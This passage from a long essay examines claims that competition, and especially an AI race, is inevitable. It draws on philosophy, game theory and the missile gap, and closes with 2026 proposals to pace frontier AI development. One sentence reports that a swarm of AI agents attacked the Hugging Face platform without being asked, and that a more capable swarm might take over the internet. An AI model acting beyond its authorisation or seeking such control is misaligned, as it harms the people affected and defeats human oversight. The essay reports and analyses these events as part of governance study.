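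Distance once provided that kind of protection. The Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, continued to forage while farmers took over most of the good land on the continents, because farmers could not reach them. Ships later removed this protection. The people of North Sentinel Island still live largely without outside contact, partly because Indian law forbids visitors to land, but their safety now depends on the restraint of a far stronger state rather than on distance.

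The expansion of the universe may one day create better barriers. Assadi cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who has written that expansion will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can affect the others. No weapon could overcome this separation unless our physics is wrong. But it will take tens of billions of years, and the universe is only about 14 billion years old. Competition could shape everyone's values long before then, and the barriers would preserve the result. They also would not stop competition within each group.

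The patient people in Christiano's argument could wait for such safety before living as they wanted, but they would have to keep their original purpose for an extremely long time. A strong defence also has a drawback: it would protect a slave society just as well as a peaceful one, and outsiders could do nothing to help the slaves.

### Whether AI could make institutions last

Each of the three conditions would have to last far longer than any human institution has. Assadi thinks advanced AI might make that possible. Written laws lose some of their intended meaning, and officials die and leave their powers to successors who disagree with them. AI systems that enforced the law would not have to age, and could keep a far more detailed record of what the founders intended. Medicine that stopped ageing might have a similar effect by letting the founders stay in office, though that would not always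 be desirable.

Computers can already protect information by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, three copies give the wrong answer about 0.03 per cent of the time, and five copies about 0.001 per cent. More copies could reduce the risk almost to nothing. But this works only if the errors are independent. If an attacker changes every copy, or if all of them contain the same mistake from the start, the majority will be wrong. Copying also doesn't show how to apply an old rule to a situation that nobody imagined when it was written.

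In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that choices made in the coming decades could have effects that last indefinitely, partly because of institutions run by AI. If he is right, people should be both more hopeful and more fearful about a world government, because the systems that kept a good constitution from gradually changing could also keep a bad one in force after everybody had come to regret it. A constitution could allow for amendment, but every procedure for changing it is also a way for competition to return.

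AI might also make beliefs last without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's opinions, repeat them to users and then train on what those users write. The paper uses simulations and records of real conversations with GPT models to test whether this reduces the variety of ideas. In the real conversations, diversity dropped suddenly and lastingly after the release of some new models. These records can't establish that the loop caused the drops, since the users and their purposes may have changed at the same time. A few years of data are also weak evidence about the next thousand. But if the effect is real, future people could end up with stable values that nobody chose, which would not satisfy Assadi.

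### Requirements, costs and failures

The conditions also affect each other. A strong defence makes world conquest harder, but it can make an agreement easier to keep, because a country would gain less by cheating. Reliable verification would help independent states trust each other and help a world government watch its citizens.

| Condition | What it requires | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
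| World government | A lasting monopoly on force, and leaders who use it against unwanted competition | Risk of a tyranny that nobody can escape, and of mistakes that no rival exposes | It never forms, breaks up or decays, or it keeps the peace but lets other competition continue |
| Strong multilateral coordination | Agreement among nearly all capable rivals, reliable verification, and penalties larger than the gain from cheating | Less secrecy, money tied up in deposits, and constant inspection | A member cheats unseen, sabotages the shared machines or becomes too strong to punish |
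| Strong defensive advantage | Safety even from much larger rivals, and control over competition inside the group | No outside help for people whom their own group mistreats, and perhaps a very long wait | Someone invents a better attack, rivals outgrow the defence, or values change before the group is safe |

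## Checking whether a call to action fits the claim

Building a world government, a binding agreement or a strong enough defence would take a great deal of work. Some people who call for that work also say that competition will win in the end, so a listener may reasonably wonder why anyone should bother. If effort can change the outcome, the outcome was not certain. Philosophers have discussed versions of this puzzle for more than two thousand years.

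### The idle argument

According to the idle argument, if an outcome is fated, acting for or against it is pointless. Cicero, in *De Fato* (44 BC; translated 1942), gives the example of a sick man. He is fated either to recover or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so he has no reason to call one. The argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero adds that it doesn't need the word "fate", since someone could argue the same way from the premise that "you will recover" has been true from all eternity.

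Suppose recovery is worth 100 to the sick man and the doctor charges 1. If he is going to recover, he gets 99 by calling the doctor and 100 by not calling. If he is not going to recover, he gets −1 by calling and 0 by not calling. Either way, he seems to do better by saving the fee. The bakery owner used the same form of reasoning when she decided to open on Sundays, and it worked because her rival's choice did not depend on hers. It fails here because calling the doctor affects whether the man recovers. If a doctor raises his chance of recovery from 30 to 90 per cent, calling one is worth 89 to him on average, and not calling is worth 30.

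Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the idle argument. According to Cicero, Chrysippus allowed that some events, such as the day of Socrates' death, might be fated whatever anyone does, but held that others are fated only together with the actions that bring them about. Laius cannot be fated to have a son whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent. Likewise, the sick man may be fated to call a doctor and to recover because of it.

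This reply shows that "it would happen whatever I did" does not follow from "it will happen". It leaves open whether the man is free to make the call. The philosopher Carneades argued that if earlier causes fixed everything, nothing would be in our power, and since something is, not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus thought fate and control were compatible. Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), reports his comparison with a stone cylinder on a slope, which needs a push to start rolling but keeps rolling because of its shape. Philosophers still disagree about whether the two are compatible, but the sick man can decide what to do without settling the question. He only needs to know his chances if he calls and if he doesn't.

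### Marx and the midwife

In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels called the victory of the working class inevitable, then ended by urging workers to unite. In *Is Marxism deterministic?*, Gasper dismisses the word "inevitable" as a rhetorical flourish, because Marx and Engels had said a few pages earlier that class struggle could also end in the ruin of both sides. But many of their followers took the word literally and still organised strikes and parties.

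In his preface to *Capital* (1867), Marx suggested how a call to action could fit a claim of inevitability. He wrote that a society cannot skip the stages of its development or abolish them by law, but it can shorten and lessen the birth pangs. On this view, people can't choose whether socialism comes, but they can affect how soon it comes and how much suffering it involves.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up among Communists in Montreal. In his Gifford lecture *The Development of Socialism from Utopia to Science*, he recalls meeting Tim Buck, the leader of the Canadian Communist Party, when he was about twelve. Cohen was dazzled because he thought Buck knew when socialism would come to Canada. It did not occur to him that Buck would therefore sit back and watch. He explains that a pregnant woman may know roughly when her baby will arrive and still need a midwife.

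The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov gave a more exact answer in an 1898 essay on the individual's role in history. The German philosopher Rudolf Stammler had objected that nobody forms a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Plekhanov replied that human action is among the causes of a revolution but not of an eclipse. Suppose an event will happen at a certain time if a sum of forces S is present, and the forecaster has counted my effort, a, as part of S. If I hear the forecast and stop working toward the event, only S − a remains. Unless somebody else takes my place, the event may come later, less completely or not at all.

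The calculation answers the idle argument, but it also shows that a forecast offers little guidance to the people whose actions it assumes. If a forecaster predicts that the revolution will succeed and has assumed that I will work for it, I can't use the forecast to decide whether to do so, because it doesn't cover what would happen if I stayed in bed.

Cohen returned to the problem in "Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism" (1986), where his solution was that Marx thought socialism inevitable because of what people would do, not in spite of it. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes an earlier footnote in which he made the same point. We can compare the working class to an army so strong that it is sure to win. It will win by fighting, so the certainty of victory gives its soldiers no reason to stop.

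### Why one more person should join

That is a reason for the army as a whole to fight, but any one soldier could object that if 100,000 soldiers are sure to win, so are 99,999, and the one who stays home won't get shot. This is Olson's problem of the large group, which arises even when the result is in doubt.

Collective action problems also threaten the forecast itself. Wolff (2011) recounts in *Gerald Allan Cohen* that Andrew Levine and Erik Olin Wright objected that Cohen's theory of history gave these problems too little weight. If workers are rational and self-interested, they may each wait for the others to act, and the revolution they were supposedly bound to make may never start. Cohen and Will Kymlicka later wrote a detailed reply, but anyone who predicts that people's actions will bring about an outcome still has to explain why enough of them will act.

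The effect on timing can give an individual a reason to join a campaign. Suppose 100,000 equally effective people together bring a reform forward by ten years, and the reform benefits 10 million people. On average, each campaigner brings it forward by about 53 minutes, which is 1,000 years of benefit across all the beneficiaries. That is a strong reason to join for someone who cares about other people. Someone who cares only about herself would count just her own 53 minutes, which may be less than the time she would spend campaigning.

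She might also join because she thinks it unfair to benefit from the reform after leaving all the work and danger to others. This reason applies even if her effort makes no difference to the result. But it depends on other people doing the work, so it gives the first few people no reason to begin.

Cohen later rejected the midwife view, calling it false and very damaging in *Hegel in Marx*, another of his Gifford lectures. Marx and Engels had believed that a social problem develops its own solution, so socialists did not need to design the society they wanted. Cohen objects that a system can fail even when nothing better is available. He also thinks that people who feel sure they will find the answer can easily believe they already have. He argues that socialists have no reason to expect a society they will like unless they design it.

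His criticism applies to more than Marxism. A campaigner who is certain that rival governments will eventually sign a treaty may spend little time on how its inspectors would work. Her position is consistent, but if the governments suddenly became willing to sign, she would have no treaty to offer them.

### The objections of Popper and Berlin

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that social scientists cannot predict the future course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, he argued, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in future. If we could work out today what scientists will discover next year, we would already have discovered it. Popper also accused his opponents of confusing trends with laws. A population may grow for centuries and then shrink because the conditions that supported its growth have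 changed.

This is a good reason to distrust a selection argument that assumes the same growth advantage for a thousand years, but a weaker objection to forecasts that would hold across many possible discoveries. A life insurer can't predict next year's medical research, but it can predict fairly accurately how many of its customers will die. Similarly, someone who forecasts that a technological race will last another four years doesn't have to predict each invention, but does have to assume that none will end the race.

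Popper also thought that a believer in historical laws could reasonably do little except help along changes that were coming anyway. He called this "social midwifery", an image Cohen later used in his own criticism of Marx. Popper preferred small reforms whose results people could check and, if necessary, reverse.

In *Historical Inevitability* (1954), Isaiah Berlin argued that if impersonal forces determine everything people do, praising or blaming them makes no sense, and we would have to abandon much of how we ordinarily talk about each other. He did not claim to have disproved determinism, but he thought people found it attractive partly because it relieved them of blame.

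Marxists have complained, as in the World Socialist Movement's *Marxism and Inevitability*, that such critics confuse their theory with fatalism. The complaint is fair if they mean Cohen's version, in which the revolution happens because people decide to make it. Jacobin adds that philosophers disagree about whether determinism rules out free will, and that claims about causes are often about probabilities. Even if we can predict that 95 per cent of drivers will speed on an empty road, each driver who speeds is still responsible.

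Even so, Berlin was right that talk of inevitability can serve as an excuse. When the head of a company says that competition forced her to skip a safety test, we can ask what running it would have cost. If it would have cost a week's sales, she could have run it and chose not to. If it would have bankrupted the company, it is more reasonable to blame whoever could have changed the rules.

### Appeals that are consistent

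People can consistently make a strong claim about the future and still ask others to act in at least four ways.

| What the speaker believes | What the action is for | What the speaker still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome will come about through people's actions | Doing what brings it about | That enough people will act |
| The outcome will come, but its timing or cost can change | Delaying it, hastening it or reducing the harm | That the change is worth the effort |
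| One actor is powerless, but a group is not | Forming the group | That the group can form and stay together |
| The outcome will come unless people take a particular step | Taking that step | That it would work and that people can take it in time |

An appeal is inconsistent if the speaker says nothing people could do, separately or together, would change the outcome, its timing or the harm it does, and then asks them to act to change it. For example, a campaigner might say, "Every bakery will open on Sundays by June, whatever owners, customers or the council do, so help us keep them closed." She has to withdraw either the forecast or the request.

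If someone points this out, she will probably reply that she meant "unless we campaign". That is a reasonable position, but she should then stop presenting the outcome as certain. If she frightens people with a 99 per cent forecast and then recruits them for a campaign that she thinks has a 40 per cent chance of keeping the bakeries closed, she must tell them that the forecast assumes nobody will campaign.

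The Mechanize essay passes this test if read as an appeal about timing, since people can hasten automation they think will come anyway. Whether they should is a separate question. An inevitable benefit may be worth hastening, but an inevitable harm may be worth delaying, as when people take precautions against death.

People may also oppose something they do not expect to change. *Prediction and Politics* (MacIntyre, 1963) opens with quotations, including one in which P. Sedgwick complains about a "habit of regarding economic inevitables as unworthy targets for opposition". A person might protest to avoid complicity, or so that later generations know some people objected. A call to protest for these reasons is compatible with any forecast, as long as nobody promises the protesters they will win.

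### "If I don't, someone else will"

People who take part in a competition they dislike often say that if they stopped, someone else would do what they were doing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975).

In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits enter a village where 100 unarmed people are about to eat lunch. Each villager has a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, and all the villagers go hungry. The following week, the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Now no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover thought it absurd to conclude that the bandits had done nothing wrong, and argued that we should count each bandit's share of the harm even when that share is too small to notice on its own.

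The bandits differ from someone who can be replaced. If one bandit stayed at home and nobody took his place, the villagers would have 100 more beans between them. If another bandit took his place, they would gain none. Glover accepted that replacement can matter to someone who judges acts by their consequences, but warned that people tend to overlook the side effects of what they do. For example, a refusal may encourage others to refuse, and taking part can make a practice seem normal.

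Replacement is also rarely certain. Suppose an engineer turns down a job on a project she thinks is harmful. There is an 80 per cent chance that an equally good engineer starts at once, which causes no delay. There is a 15 per cent chance that the company finds a slower one, which delays the project by 10 days, and a 5 per cent chance that it finds nobody for months, which delays it by 60 days. The expected delay is 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 60, or 4.5 days.

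If forty engineers in her position refused, the delay could be longer than 180 days (40 × 4.5), because each refusal would leave the company with fewer good candidates. For a junior post with hundreds of applicants, one refusal might have almost no effect. She might also do more good by taking the job and arguing for better safeguards, or by giving away part of her salary. She can no longer assume that her choice makes no difference, but the calculation doesn't prove that she should refuse.

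Companies and governments use a stronger version of the excuse, which is that whoever took their place would be worse. Suppose a company thinks the risk of disaster from some technology is 20 per cent if a careless rival leads its development, and 10 per cent if the company leads instead. Entering the race gives the company an even chance of leading, which would reduce the overall risk to 15 per cent. But if its entry also makes everyone hurry, adding 6 percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the total is 21 per cent, slightly worse than if it had stayed out.

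Outsiders also have reason to doubt a company that says it must take part because it is the most careful. If five companies each say this, at least four are wrong. The argument can still be sound for the fifth, but a company's own confidence is poor evidence that it is the most careful.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also change the result by changing what people do when they hear it. Merton's "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948) gives the example of a sound bank that fails because of a false rumour that it is about to fail. Customers rush to withdraw their money, and no bank keeps enough cash to pay them all at once. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the legend, Laius abandoned his baby son because an oracle had said the boy would kill him, so Oedipus did not recognise his father when he killed him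 in a quarrel on the road.

Suppose two rivals will probably race if they believe a race is likely. The real chance of a race is 20 per cent if they think it is below 50 per cent, and 90 per cent if they think it is above 50. A trusted forecaster who announces 20 per cent will be right, and so will one who announces 90. We therefore can't tell from the forecaster's record whether the race was bound to happen without also knowing what would have happened if she had announced the other number.

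Now suppose the rivals fear a race so much that they negotiate whenever they think one is likely. If they think the chance is below 50 per cent, they do nothing and the real chance is 90 per cent. If they think it is above 50, they negotiate and the real chance falls to 20. A forecaster who publicly announces either 20 or 90 will therefore be wrong. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast is possible if people's reactions change gradually with the forecast instead of jumping. In this example, the real chance of a race would have to fall smoothly from 90 per cent to 20 as the rivals' estimate of it rose, and at some point the two would be equal.

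A warning succeeds when it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Kennedy's forecast of many more nuclear powers may have been such a warning. But critics can easily mistake a successful warning for a false alarm. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether people changed what they were doing because of the warning, and whether the change was large enough to affect the outcome.

Self-fulfilling forecasts can be useful too. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (boyd, 2024) cites Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi's finding that scientists and engineers at NASA describe future missions almost as if they were certain to happen. Messeri and Vertesi call these descriptions "projectories". The confidence helps teams work together on missions that may lose their funding. boyd notes that tight budgets and political pressure limit NASA's plans, and thinks AI companies' visions of the future face fewer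 such limits. She would rather ask how a technology changes the chances of different futures, as a doctor does with chemotherapy.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about how fast his country's factories were producing missiles. American politicians, including Kennedy, warned that the United States was falling behind. The expected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

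| | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch |
|---|---|
| American intelligence estimate in February 1960, for mid-1961 | 140 to 200 |
| American intelligence estimate in September 1961, for that time | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The 1960 estimate was at least 35 times too high. The United States already had several dozen such missiles in 1961, so the gap was in America's favour. Photographs from the first spy satellites did much to correct the error.

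The United States nevertheless built a much larger force, and by 1967 it had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union also built many more and passed that number around 1970. The forecast that the Soviet Union would be far ahead in 1961 was wrong, but the fear it caused strengthened the case for an American build-up, which gave Soviet leaders another reason to build. The forecast may therefore have helped to bring about the arms race it seemed to describe.

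The arms race had causes other than the mistaken forecast. Kennedy's government learned in 1961 that there was no missile gap and expanded its missile force anyway, partly under pressure from Congress and the air force. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to build, especially after it had to withdraw its missiles from Cuba in 1962. The two countries might well have had an arms race without the mistake, though perhaps a slower or smaller one. Still, the case shows that a government can sincerely believe it is losing a race in which it has a large lead.

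### Talk of an AI race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed similar dangers in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018). Politicians and journalists had begun to describe AI as a race between countries. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China had announced a plan to become the leader by 2030. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that a real race could make developers neglect safety, and that victory could give one group too much power. They argued that talk of a race was dangerous even if nobody was racing yet, because it encourages people to see researchers in other countries as enemies and makes careful discussion of risks seem like a luxury. They suggested describing AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

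In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that the United States and China were racing to build superintelligence. He found little evidence that China was making an all-out attempt to build it first, and warned that American talk of such a race could provoke one. His evidence only covers events up to 2025, and governments can change their plans quickly. He may also underestimate what a government can hide, although an all-out effort would need large numbers of chips and power stations, which are hard to conceal.

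The stag hunt shows how talk alone could have such an effect. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, a country that sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival will hold back can expect 2.0 from holding back and 1.8 from racing. If alarming speeches lower that estimate to 30 per cent, holding back is worth 1.5 and racing 1.6, so the country races, although its rival has done nothing new. Its rival may then cite that decision as proof that the speeches were right.

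It is harder to show that this has happened. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. The study found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such stories can reinforce themselves, because governments that have made promises and investments then need results. But the four countries' policies developed differently, so a shared belief that AI is coming evidently leaves governments a good deal to decide.

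Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse three texts, one each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI will wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed up AI development; and the DAIR institute, which concentrates on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. They argue that all three kinds of story make the future seem predetermined and so leave fewer policies to consider. Three texts can't establish what governments did in response, and the argument doesn't fit some of the texts well. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that MIRI calls for international action to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and that DAIR says people can refuse to build harmful systems. MIRI's warning describes what will happen unless people stop it, a condition that critics overlook when they treat every frightening forecast as fatalism.

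Avoiding the word "race" would not end a real one. If a rival is in fact racing, a government needs to know, and someone who keeps quiet for fear of provoking a race may leave it unprepared. The best safeguard is to be specific. "China is spending heavily on AI" is a different claim from "China is trying to reach superintelligence before anyone else", and someone who makes the second claim should give evidence for it and say what would change their mind.

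### The closing appeal of "Meditations on Moloch"

Alexander's essay describes competition as a god that destroys everything people value, but it ends with a call to defeat it. He argues that people will soon create something far more powerful than themselves, probably a superintelligent AI. If it served human values rather than the blind results of competition, it could rule the universe as a gardener looks after a garden, and no competitor would be strong enough to ruin things for everyone else. He thinks this is the only way to stop competition from eventually wearing away all human values, and he wants people to try.

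Alexander's call to action is consistent with his forecast, even though he portrays competition as an unbeatable god, because the forecast is conditional. He warns that competition will destroy what we value unless a power with human values takes control first. He also believes that the restraints on competition hold for now, so people have some time to act.

The harder problem is how to take the step Alexander recommends. Several companies or countries might try to build the gardener, the ruler that is supposed to end all competition, and each would worry that a less careful rival would finish first. People would therefore have to restrain that race before they had the gardener. Alexander counts coordination among the forces that still hold competition back, so he can consistently hope for this. But if people can coordinate well enough to build the gardener safely, they might also be able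 to solve some of their other problems without it, which weakens his claim that it is the only way.

Alexander's appeal could also make the danger worse. Five teams could read the essay and each decide that its own AI should be the gardener, telling itself that otherwise somebody with worse values will build one. But in the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, extra teams can make a disaster more likely. A reader who wants to help should therefore ask whether joining would make a careful winner more likely or just add a competitor. For many readers, working on an agreement between the existing teams may be a better response than starting a sixth.

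## Applying the tests to the 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked for help in reaching such an agreement. They signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted companies and governments to be able to slow down if AI research began to speed up beyond anyone's control, but they did not ask anyone to do so yet.

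### What people said and did

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on companies to improve their models more slowly. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. He was also worried because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

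Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

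Six days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had also called for international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then endorsed Amodei's proposal, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. That same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to Amodei's first step, and the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

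On 30 November both companies published new proposals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law and described what Anthropic was already doing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

| Measure | Status on 2 December 2026 | What it delays |
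|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is doing this and may extend it | Pretraining of its next model |
| Wait of 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" | Anthropic has announced it as an experiment | Use of that model in research to make later models more capable |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Amodei proposes it as a possible legal requirement | Use of a new frontier model to develop more capable ones |
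| Pause in September | OpenAI reports having done this | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Safeguards required at each capability threshold | Altman, Brockman and Amodei all propose versions of this | Progress beyond the threshold |

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows human values and intentions. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

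Some critics want much more, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Others doubt that Amodei wants to slow down at all. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

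### Which inevitability claims they made

The employees wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The first claim is about a lone actor. The second is about the tools coordination would need, which the signatories evidently think people could supply, since they asked a government to help. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, made both points in a comment on the statement, writing that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally, so everyone must coordinate.

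Amodei rejects the unconditional claim. He objects to people who treat AI development as having a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the chance depends on how developers and governments behave. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had also said that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

These people are less clear about what they want than about what they deny. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. On that reading, a company could double its speed and still be pacing. Amodei defines pacing as companies taking "adequate time" to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming it. He doesn't say what rate of progress would be too fast, so two people could disagree about whether anyone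 had paced development in a given year.

His warning about the swarm does cover a definite period, the 6 to 12 months from September 2026, which ends in September 2027. But he wrote that such a swarm "could be capable" of the attack, so if no attack happens by then, that would not show he was wrong.

### Whether the companies are stuck in a race

Selection has had little time to work on a handful of companies within a few months, so the racing argument is the one that applies here. Selection could still matter later if investors moved their money to whichever company went fastest. They didn't do so immediately. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, and Anthropic had been listed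 for only eleven days. The rise suggests at most that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss.

Amodei and Altman both say they would like everyone to slow down. That is weak evidence about their preferences, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains when its rivals slow down and would call for restraint whether or not it meant to take part. Actions that put a company at a competitive disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI describes its September pause as having "a real competitive cost", and Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither has published an estimate of the loss.

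Altman and Brockman also complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. If the complaint is sincere, the companies may be in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing are both equilibria and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In that case, one would hope to see a company slow down because a rival had. So far each has given its own reasons for slowing down, and neither has published anything showing that OpenAI's pause led to Anthropic's delay.

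### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of how one company can change the others a "race to the top." Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some people take jobs there because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few recruits do this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He stresses that the phrase does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

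The mechanism works by changing the payoffs. Suppose a safety practice costs a company 3 and wins it recruits worth 4 from rivals that lack it. If it is the only company to adopt the practice, it gains 1, and its rivals lose staff until they copy it. Once they all have, no company has an advantage, but one that dropped the practice would save 3 and lose recruits worth 4. The pressure that made every bakery open on Sundays can therefore make every company keep a safeguard.

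If a practice costs 10 and attracts recruits worth 4, no company will adopt it for the sake of recruiting. So the race to the top should work best for safeguards that are cheap and easy to see. But slowing down is expensive, and outsiders can hardly see it.

Amodei also admits that a leading company does more to raise its rivals' standards, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first does not justify the second, because he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. He adds that Amodei accepts that a company can raise its rivals' standards without being in the lead, though to a lesser extent.

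The evidence for the mechanism is mostly Amodei's own account of conversations with recruits. Mowshowitz points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, and other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care. Embedded evaluators are a more public example. Anthropic committed to them in September, and Altman supported giving independent evaluators access soon afterwards. But OpenAI had just had the Hugging Face incident, and Washington was pressing for similar steps, so he may not have been responding to Anthropic's example.

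### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. The blogger still believes that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its 26 October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

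He has the same complaint about the 14-day wait. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work counts. By his reading of the essay, an evaluator could judge which work qualifies, but nobody has committed to recording which projects use a new model during the two weeks.

Embedded evaluators are the obvious reply, and Anthropic has begun working with them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent from August to October examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. An evaluator with that access could confirm in December that pretraining had not begun, but would find it harder to confirm that it would otherwise have begun in November, unless someone had kept the earlier plans. Amodei himself argued for outside checks, writing of Anthropic's risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei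 Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out that sentence and adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so access alone doesn't let the public check anything.

Delaying the start of training also may not delay the finish, because a company can use the extra weeks to prepare better data and methods, and then train faster. A company that delays pretraining could also put more effort into later stages of training, just as the navies turned from battleships to cruisers. Anthropic has moved dozens of people out of its teams for pretraining and reinforcement learning, a later stage, which is evidence against such a shift, though the company is the only source for the number.

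The companies have also kept releasing models. The Tribune cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. The blogger lists Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models released on 9 November. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so these releases do not contradict him, though they are a fair objection to anyone who says that the companies stopped. Claude Opus 5.5 must also have been nearly finished when he wrote the essay. Releases in the second half of 2027 will be better evidence, because companies will have trained those models after making their promises.

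Like the naval treaties, this attempt involves few actors, but violations are much easier to conceal than in earlier cases of restraint. Data centres are large and visible, but outsiders cannot see what a company trains in them or whether it uses its newest model to do the training. The temptation to defect is also strong, and there is no good substitute for having the most capable model.

### Whether the rules would favour the leaders

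The Tech Trenches blogger thinks the law Amodei wants would protect the companies already in front. Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion by selling shares, can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a wait of up to 90 days. A smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. If compliance cost $100 million, for example, that would be about 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic raised, but a tenth of the funds of a company with $1 billion.

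He also describes a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress in October. It would have let a federal judge halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it would have overridden some state laws. A few weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states are free to exceed. By then an Anthropic employee had said the company would revise the part about state laws. Outsiders can reasonably wait to see which version the company's lobbyists support.

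The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt. A self-interested motive also doesn't make a rule bad. DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs, which helped the ban work. If high costs did keep newcomers out, the remaining companies could reach an agreement more easily, but fewer people would control a very powerful technology. Legislators could reduce this risk by having the government pay for the tests.

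### Whether China would catch up

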